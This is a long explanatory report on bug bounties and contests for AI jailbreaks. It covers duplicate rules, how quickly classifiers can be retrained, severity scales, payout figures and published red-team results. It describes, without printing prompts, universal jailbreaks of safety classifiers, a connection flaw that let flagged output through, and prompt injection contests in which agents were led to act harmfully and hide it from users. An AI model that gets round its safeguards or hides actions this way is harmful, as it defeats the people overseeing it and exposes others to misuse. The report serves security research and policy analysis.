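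A rubric based on an unrestricted model's answers measures only how closely another answer resembles them. If the unrestricted model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake can end up in the rubric and earn points. Anthropic also accepts that more research is needed on how much a jailbreak degrades the help an attacker gets. Outside finders can't do the grading in advance because they have no access to the unrestricted model.

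### When two jailbreaks are the same

Software bounties normally pay only the first person to report a bug. This rule is simple to apply when two reports lead to the same faulty line of code, and the second finder can see why they received no payment.

The jailbreak bounties have also favoured new or first discoveries, so someone has to decide whether two prompts are the same jailbreak. The prompts may use the same idea but have almost no words in common.

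A company could not afford to pay for every new wording of a jailbreak. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues had a language model imitate known jailbreaks, requesting 1,000 variations for each strategy. Not all of these would have worked, but a finder could use the same method to flood a bounty programme with supposedly new discoveries. If the company instead treats every prompt based on a vaguely similar idea as a duplicate, people have no reason to report a variation that gets past its latest fix.

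One reasonable test would be whether the fix for the earlier report also blocks the prompt in the later one. If it does, the company has learned little from the second report. If the second prompt still works, the company needs to know about it, even if the idea is familiar. But the finder has to trust the company to run the test honestly, on a classifier he can't inspect.

### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed

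In the study by Piao and colleagues, OpenAI and one other vendor excluded AI flaws because they could not patch them. Google took nearly the same position, stating that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

A software patch makes the old exploit fail every time for everyone who has installed it. A jailbreak is rarely caused by faulty code, but a developer can retrain a classifier to block it. Two sets of experiments suggest that retraining can be quick and can block more than the exact prompt reported.

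Peng and colleagues tested six known jailbreak strategies, assuming that a developer had seen one successful example of each. They used machine-written variations of these examples, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a classifier that screens user input. New attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often, and modified strategies that were not in the training data succeeded 93.6% less often.

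When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations. This is a strong argument for paying for jailbreak reports. One good example may be enough for a developer to block a whole family of attacks, but the developer has to get that example first, and Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties as one source.

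Anthropic tried the method in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier version of its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Anthropic warned that putting it into production could add days. That is still fast compared with ordinary software, where a vendor may expect 90 days to fix a flaw.

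The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions. Its false alarm rate on GPQA-bio, a set of difficult biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected training on more examples of harmless advanced biology to reduce this, but gave no results to confirm it. Each such fix may block a few more legitimate answers for biologists, so a developer that retrains after every report has to track the cumulative increase in false alarms.

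The fall to 0.53% is also less reassuring than it looks. The people who wrote the later prompts were trying to get round the old classifier, not the new one. Some of them had probably used the same tricks in the earlier half, which would make the later half easier to block. If the halves were equal in size, 0.53% is still about 42 successful prompts out of 8,000. The test shows that Anthropic can quickly block attacks resembling ones it has seen, but it can't show how long a determined person would need to find a new attack that works.

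Anthropic expected some future attacks to get past these defences entirely. Under its plans, adjusting the classifiers can often take 1 to 10 days, while developing new kinds of defence would take weeks or months. It predicted that a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. At one day in five, anyone who could use a search engine would be able to bypass the safeguards on about 73 days a year.

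Anthropic can tolerate this because it assumes that a novice trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stops working after a few days would not give him all of them. Peng and colleagues make the general point that rapid response is a poor defence when one harmful output is enough to do serious damage. For example, a fraudster who wants one convincing letter can get it long before the jailbreak is fixed.

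Rapid response also works only while the developer controls the service. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have released models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and a new classifier on the developer's servers does not protect those copies. Old software has a similar problem because many people never install updates, but they usually want the patch, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it will not.

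### When the same jailbreak works elsewhere

Peng and colleagues tried their six strategies against models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. All but one of the 18 combinations worked at least once, which shows that an idea that works on one company's model is worth trying on the others. However, several of the strategies adapt the wording to the target, so the same text may not have worked on all three companies' models, and the models are now old.

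Software products from different vendors can share a flaw too. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging component used in a huge number of products. Repairing all those products was laborious, but only one component needed correcting, and its maintainers could issue a new version for everyone.

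When two AI developers' models have the same weakness, there is usually no shared component to fix. Each developer must train its own classifier, and needs an example of the attack to do so. The NDAs in private bounties make it hard for the finder to share an example with both developers.

Rewards are probably also lower because the same attack can work on several companies' models. A developer that pays for a jailbreak gets a better defence for its own model. If the jailbreak also works on four other companies' models, the report may be worth several times as much to the industry, but no single company has a reason to pay the full amount.

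Companies that build products on another developer's model can restrict what their own products do, but they cannot retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws. Without that information, a researcher may send a valid report to a company that cannot fix the flaw.

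### How serious is it?

Bounty rewards usually depend on how serious a flaw is, so a bounty needs a way to rate severity. Cimpanu (2023), in *New CVSSv4 vulnerability scoring system is out*, describes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as the most widely used way of rating software flaws. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard, which has a maximum score of 10. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, hardware and software vendors developed CVSS because people wanted a uniform method. Organisations that constantly have patches to install now use the scores as well.

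The CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage results. A flaw scores higher if the attacker can reach it over the internet, needs no account and doesn't have to trick anybody. The damage part covers whether data stays secret and accurate and whether systems keep running. Log4Shell scored the maximum of 10.

Severity scores for software bugs don't fit jailbreaks well. A model that explains how to make a weapon has leaked no customer data and is running normally, so the damage part of the score would be close to zero. In response, some companies have written their own severity scales for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found four vendors with such scales, including Microsoft and Google.

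Anthropic proposed a common industry scale for jailbreak severity on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Claude Fable 5 after a suspension. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies helping to draft it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the proposal "explicitly modeled" on CVSS. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

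The level depends on four axes. One is capability gain, which is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. A jailbreak gets the top mark of 4 if it produces expert-level work or makes experts significantly faster, and misuse would have severe consequences. Graders are supposed to lower the mark if the model gives many wrong answers along with the right ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

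Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that helps with only one vulnerability scores zero. Breadth is close to what "universal" means in bounties, although people use that word differently. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, applies it to "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that unlocked almost any forbidden subject. In the biology bounties, a universal technique only has to work throughout one field.

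Ease of weaponization describes how much effort it takes to go from knowing the technique to running an attack. The relevant expertise is skill with language models, whereas for capability gain it is skill in hacking. A jailbreak that is very useful to professional hackers can still score low on ease of weaponization if only an experienced jailbreaker can get it to work.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It is highest for techniques that are already public, and zero for a jailbreak that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential.

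Graders add up the four marks to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Anthropic allows them to raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak, or is unlikely to be fixed soon. The last reason is relevant to the argument about patching, because Anthropic evidently expects some jailbreaks to exploit abilities so basic to the model that blocking them will take a long time.

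Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, and got it to find Log4Shell, the jailbreak would have been serious. No other tool could have done that, so the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

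Severity ratings on Anthropic's scale can fall over time, but CVSS base scores don't. Log4Shell still has a base score of 10, because a server that nobody has updated is as exposed as it ever was. The difference makes sense because CVSS rates the flaw in the server, while Anthropic's scale rates how much the model helped an attacker.

Anthropic counts comparable public resources as part of what attackers already have, and its discussion of vulnerability-finding includes other companies' models among them. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 become less serious on this scale, even though Anthropic has fixed nothing. This is probably the right way to measure how much extra danger a jailbreak creates. It would be a poor way to decide what to pay a finder, because the reward could shrink from one month to the next when another company releases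 a model.

Discoverability would be an even worse basis for payment. A jailbreak scores higher once it has spread widely on social media than while its finder keeps it confidential, so a company that paid by severity level could end up paying discreet researchers less. Anthropic has not proposed this, and presents the scale as a way for developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. The scale would need changes before anyone used it to set payments.

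## What payment records and report volumes show

OpenAI advertises rewards of up to $100,000 for flaws in its systems, but in early 2026 its average payment was about $591. That average comes from its Security Bug Bounty, which does not pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic publish very little about their private bounties for jailbreaks, so outsiders know mostly about payments for other kinds of flaws.

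### OpenAI's security payments

OpenAI accepted reports of 14 flaws within about a day of opening its bug bounty in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported an average payment of $1,287.50, although most were between $200 and $300. One finder received $6,500, more than a third of the total, and the other payments averaged $887.

By mid-June, OpenAI had accepted 50 flaws and the average payment had fallen to about $786, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Even if each flaw came from a different person, about 99% of the researchers who had signed up had earned nothing, though many had probably never tested anything.

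eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* put the total at 209 rewarded reports in March 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine put it at 409 a year later. OpenAI therefore rewarded about as many flaws in the third year as in the first two combined. It had raised the maximum reward at the start of that third year, but it also released new products, and AI tools made it easier to look for bugs. The extra money may not have been the reason.

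A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gave the security total as 417 and the average payment over the previous three months as $590.95. At the previous year's pace, OpenAI would have rewarded about 50 flaws in those three months, for slightly less than $30,000 in total, so it is very unlikely that anyone received the $100,000 maximum in that period.

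The typical finder probably received less than the average, because a few large payments raise the average. If OpenAI had paid $250 each for 19 minor flaws and $6,500 for one serious flaw, the average would be $562.50, close to the real figure, but 19 of the 20 finders would have received less than half of that.

The average also leaves out reports that earned nothing. Under OpenAI's older rules on Bugcrowd, for example, findings classed as informational earned no money. A researcher who files five reports and gets $591 for only one of them has earned about $118 per report, not accounting for time spent on searches that found nothing.

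These figures predate the November 2026 increase in OpenAI's rewards, which Punto Informatico had described as rather low compared with its competitors'. OpenAI announced the increase for medium, high and critical findings. The average payment would be about $2,400 if every payment quadrupled, but it will rise much less if most of the flaws OpenAI rewards are minor.

### Six payments for safety flaws

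Quinn reported that OpenAI had paid for two flaws within days of opening the Safety Bug Bounty, at an average of $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that the number had reached six by June 2026, and that the average for the last three months was $250. That is the minimum reward, so every finder OpenAI paid in that period got $250. If all four later payments were for that amount, OpenAI had spent about $2,000 in total.

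The forum author considers six rewards low for a programme that began in July 2025, but that date is probably wrong. OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026 and called it new. The author may have meant an earlier private version, but the announcement doesn't mention one. Six rewards in about three months is about two a month, which is still low compared with about 17 a month in the security bounty.

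The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Other possibilities are that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it has accepted or rejected, or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Strict rules, such as the 50% requirement for prompt injection, may matter at least as much as robustness. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) adds that OpenAI rejects issues that are easy to find or already widely known. OpenAI's staff can also move a report from one bounty to the other, so the security total may include some flaws first submitted as safety problems.

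### Payments for ordinary software flaws

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined bounties for two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190, according to the passage quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards*. That is an average of about $1,160 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Both are well above OpenAI's $591, even before adjusting for inflation, but the browser flaws may have been more serious.

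Outsiders who reported through the bounties found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The rewards cost Google an average of $485 a day and Mozilla $658, according to Network Computing. By comparison, Finifter and colleagues estimated that one developer on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and $50,000 in overheads.

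On this basis, the researchers concluded that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring people to find the same flaws. SecurityWeek put the upper end at hundreds of times. The range is so wide that the result must depend heavily on how many flaws one expects an employee to find. The daily figures also cover only rewards, not the wages of the people who check the reports. That omission matters more now that bad reports are so easy to produce.

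Google's spending has grown a lot since then, reaching $17 million in bounty payments for 2025, according to a SecurityWeek headline. At $591 each, the 417 security flaws OpenAI rewarded over three years would have cost it about $246,000. The true total is probably somewhat higher, since the early averages were higher, but it is likely to be a tiny fraction of what Google pays. Google also has far more products to test.

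### What happened when Google paid more

Google's records are some of the best evidence on whether higher rewards bring in better reports. In July 2024 the company roughly tripled the top advertised rewards in its main bounty, after barely changing them since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the results before and after the increase. Most of the research team worked at Google, and they had access to data that outsiders don't have. Their sample contained 957 distinct vulnerabilities reported by 487 people over two years, or about two each.

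Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after raising its rewards, an increase of roughly 37%. The researchers could not definitively establish that the higher rewards caused the overall increase. The results were clearer for the most valuable flaws, which the higher rewards mainly targeted.

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly finders responded to payment by calculating an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. If payments doubled and the number of flaws rose by 50%, for example, the elasticity would be 0.5. They used the amounts Google actually paid because the published tables give only maximums, and Google's reviewers then add bonuses or make deductions based on how exploitable the flaw is and how good the report is. The elasticity was positive, and particularly high for valuable flaws.

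Some of the increase came from experienced participants who turned to higher-value targets. Google also gained a few highly productive newcomers, although the total number of newcomers did not rise. Google's was the only large bounty programme whose rewards increased during the period, so some of these people may have switched from other companies' programmes. An AI developer that raised its rewards might also attract better finders, partly by drawing them away from competitors.

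The study is good evidence that money affects what bug hunters work on. It doesn't show that higher rewards stop anyone from selling flaws elsewhere, because it covers only flaws reported to Google. The researchers also ended their main analysis in December 2024, partly to avoid the effects of AI tools that became popular with bug hunters the following year.

### The flood of AI-generated reports

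Even in the period Wang and colleagues studied, most reports to Google did not lead to a confirmed bug. AI has made the problem much worse, because anyone can now ask a model to inspect some code, then submit whatever it produces. This takes the sender a few minutes, but the recipient may need hours to establish that the bug doesn't exist.

The bounty for curl, a free data-transfer tool that a small team maintains, was one of the early bounties to close. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*) that the project received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. The team once received seven reports in 16 hours, none of them valid. Stenberg closed the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive for poorly researched reports, whether or not AI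 had written them.

In 2025, curl received about twice as many reports as in 2024, but the share that were valid fell from about 15% to under 5%. The number of real findings therefore apparently fell by more than a third, perhaps because, as Stenberg suggested, people had already found the easier flaws. His team had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, compared with fewer than seven before. Each report also took longer to check. When he asked follow-up questions, some senders pasted them into an AI and sent back its answer.

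GitHub, the code-hosting service, kept its bounty but announced stricter rules in May, according to 石川 (2026), *「AIを使った未検証の報告は単なるノイズ」 GitHubがバグ報奨金制度を厳格化*, an article for the Japanese news site @IT. Researchers may use AI tools, but a person must reproduce the flaw before reporting it and supply a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. GitHub also said that users are responsible for what happens when they give an AI tool material that an attacker prepared, which excludes some reports of prompt injection.

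In July GitHub went further and split the bounty in two. Cassell (2026), in *Next chapter*, announced the change, and The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) listed the new rates, which took effect on 27 July:

| Severity | Old public reward | New public reward | Invite-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
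| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The invite-only rates are within the old public ranges, so established researchers can mostly earn what they could before, while newcomers get half or less. To qualify for an invitation, a researcher must have reported one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. Researchers without a sufficient record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions. Someone whose first report is a critical flaw earns at least $10,000 less than under the old terms, but may earn the higher rates afterwards.

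Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, said in Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026) that the number of legitimate reports had grown, alongside a sharp increase in reports that showed no real impact. A company with more of both to read can raise its standards, hire more people to check reports, or limit who may send them.

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. It had warned in March about AI-generated reports that described imaginary bugs, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter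 of 2027.

Google's pause is narrower than some headlines implied. The company still accepts reports about the open-source supply chain, the process by which software is built and distributed, and may take some product reports through its cloud bounty. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* also mentions that Intel suspended a bounty that offered up to $100,000 per flaw. Experts suspect AI-generated reports were the reason, but Intel has not confirmed it.

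Better checking can make AI findings useful. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became reports. Some of the rest may have been duplicates rather than errors, but somebody still had to sort through them.

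Companies can also run these tools on their own code before outsiders do. The Hacker News notes that an internal team can give an AI agent details of the running system and have it check every change to the code. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce flaws and test fixes, Pogorelec reports. Outside researchers may therefore earn less from easy bugs even if the advertised rewards stay the same. Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present its November increase as a response to the flood of reports. However, its new bonus for reliable demonstrations rewards evidence that low-effort reports lack.

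### Whether jailbreak bounties face the same problem

There is no public evidence that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed a jailbreak bounty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private programmes are less exposed to this problem because the companies choose who may take part and can remove anyone who submits worthless reports. Someone removed from a public bounty may return with a new account.

A false jailbreak report is also easier to check than a false software report in one respect, because the developer can run the prompt on its own model and see whether it answers the set questions. Software engineers may have to reconstruct an elaborate attack to show that it is impossible. The forum author suggests having a language model grade submissions so that developers can open more bounties to the public. Automatic grading could work well for obvious failures, but biology experts would still need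 to check answers that looked dangerous.

If a flood of reports did come, many would probably be working variations of known jailbreaks, which are harder to dismiss than imaginary bugs. Anthropic's public form is more exposed to this than its private bounty, but it offers no payment, so people have less reason to flood it.

Selective admission also shuts out talented hobbyists. GitHub at least lets newcomers earn an invitation through a public bounty, but OpenAI has no public jailbreak bounty where they could do the same.

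Outsiders also cannot tell whether a private programme is succeeding or failing. If OpenAI went a year without paying anyone the $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak, its safeguards might be excellent, or it might have admitted only a few people who each tried for an afternoon. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, how long they spent and why OpenAI rejected their attempts, all of which it could publish without revealing any prompts.

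## What jailbreak contests show about the cost of finding one

Evidence on how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak comes mostly from contests, along with the few bounty rounds whose results Anthropic has published. Contests work much like experiments, because everyone attacks the same models, has to get the same questions answered and faces the same grading. The organiser can also estimate how long participants took. That time affects how much a jailbreak can sell for, since few people would pay much for one they could find themselves in an afternoon.

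### Two months without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's first large test was a bounty round on a prototype of its classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the company received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons.

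An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's, as in Anthropic's later pre-release tests. Participants submitted 113 reports over two months. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five.

Anthropic's figure of over 3,000 hours is the cautious end of a range. The best estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant on average. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each account was active, then calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in a paid survey. They warn that these self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

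The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for Anthropic to have sold it, and a safeguard that blocks so much is harder to get past. The participants' partial successes were also weaker than their scores suggest, because the best reports mostly exploited flaws in the grading instead of defeating the classifiers.

One reported jailbreak looked universal at first, but it depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers. The mistake let through up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after a classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this jailbreak against the classifiers, which is fair when judging the classifiers themselves. But the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, and Anthropic has since said that it treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

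Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic evidently saw some value in partial results too, because it paid out $95,000 in total, only about $3,000 of it for the survey.

Sharma and colleagues argue for concentrating on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). The model assumes that every step is equally hard, but in the test more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. A real attacker's chances would therefore depend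 heavily on which questions they needed to ask.

### Four winners in a week

Anthropic opened a different version of the classifiers to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

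Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The 339 includes only people who got past the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than four in 339, though nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

Only the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova passed with what Anthropic considered a fully universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline. He had to change it substantially for some questions and supply parts of the last answer himself, which a novice could not have done. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the advertised $30,000 and added $25,000 for the two winners who had not qualified for a prize, for a total of $55,000 across the four teams.

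A strategy that had worked on seven questions still needed adapting for the eighth. Anthropic found that people who had passed seven spent at least three more hours actively working on the eighth. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader.

The company estimated that each of the four winners had needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. These are the best-known figures for how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, although only one of the four winners found a clearly universal one.

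### What a jailbreak does to the answers

The jailbroken answers in the public challenge were usually less detailed than an unrestricted model's. Across the eight questions, the average scores for passing jailbreaks totaled 38.7 points, compared with about 56 for the unrestricted model, so the jailbreaks recovered roughly 69% of the detail. The jailbreaks scored slightly higher on the second question, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the unrestricted model's score as consistently much higher.

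These scores do not show how much detail a jailbroken answer has to lose. On most questions, the average passing answer scored barely above the pass mark, as one would expect if participants moved on as soon as they passed. Anthropic acknowledges this. Someone who wanted the information rather than the prize would have kept trying for a more detailed answer.

A later experiment avoids the problem by giving the jailbroken model a standard science test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under the first attack and to 32.3% under the second. Random guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options. A buyer of the second jailbreak would have received advice from a model that had lost most of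 its expertise, and might not have noticed.

The gap between 49% and 32.3% also suggests that better attacks need not reduce quality so much. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports this with 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's bounty. It would be unwise to keep relying on the quality loss seen in 2025 as a second line of defence.

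### How the hours changed as the classifiers improved

Cunningham and colleagues also published results for four successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Participants again had eight questions, and a jailbreak counted as "high-risk" only if it passed on more than five.

| Version | Queries sent | High-risk jailbreaks | Of which answered all eight | Finders' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average for the four |
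| Classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 for the one |
| Two-stage version with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average for the five |
| Production version, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 for the one |

The hours don't rise steadily from one version to the next. They vary with who takes part, and an average over one to five people is weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer to count high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries, which fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051.

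The apparently large improvement rests on a single jailbreak in the production version. If that version had been no better than the last generation, 198,000 queries should have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weaker than the difference in rates suggests. The classifiers probably did get better, especially as the researchers had changed the rules to encourage universal jailbreaks and had given participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two versions, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like.

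The production version has the most useful record of effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak. Its finder said it had taken 30 hours, so the effort needed to find it depends on whether the other participants' time is counted.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

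### Government testers and FAR.AI

Government testers have had more success than most contestants. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test safeguards for developers, often before release. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* states that over two years the institute's team has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two institutes found several universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's classifiers. One led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking the attack. But Anthropic had given the testers help that no contestant or criminal would get: unprotected versions of the model, documents about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. Their success shows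 that the weaknesses exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how long an outsider would take to find them.

The non-profit FAR.AI has tried to estimate how much an outsider would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested the models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, reports no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Costs varied more than a hundredfold between the models, so the cheapest would cost less than about $140 to jailbreak if FAR.AI measured that difference from the $14,000 figure.

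The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) paper compares random combinations of attacks with combinations that an expert helped to choose. The expert-guided combinations produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so even where jailbreaks are plentiful, skill makes them quicker to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (who runs FAR.AI) put the number of universal jailbreaks at tens to hundreds in each of the two weaker models, and note that the ingredients were simple and publicly available.

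A newer model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had already withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

The $14,000 is a lower bound because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the two stronger models and so could not say what one would cost. Someone else has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who don't say how much effort it took.

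Single harmful answers are much easier to get than universal jailbreaks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model, without a human expert, to try 7,826 harmful requests across ten categories. The researchers counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. They confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 figure isn't comparable with the other two because that model faced only two of the four kinds of attack.

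The study's conclusion that even the best models are "reliably breakable" is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5. Most of the requests fell outside the narrow fields that the strongest classifiers guard, and 620 successes in hundreds of thousands of attempts do not amount to one method that works on demand. But someone who wants a single forbidden answer on an ordinary subject may be able to get it at almost no cost.

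### Gray Swan's Arena

Most public contests take place on the Arena, a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Its first championship, in September and October 2024, drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models for $40,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2024). In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that contestants often broke open-weight models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

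Later contests have moved from chatbots to agents. In spring 2025, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800, with funding from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and government experts as judges. According to Gray Swan, all the Arena's contests together had paid out more than $300,000 by August 2025.

The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a single contest worth about as much. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Prompt injection isn't jailbreaking, but the contests still provide evidence about how the number of attacks people find changes with effort.

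The fullest published results come from an earlier prompt injection contest with a $40,000 prize pool. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Overall, about one attempt in 31 succeeded, with rates ranging from one in 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to one in 200 for Claude Opus 4.5.

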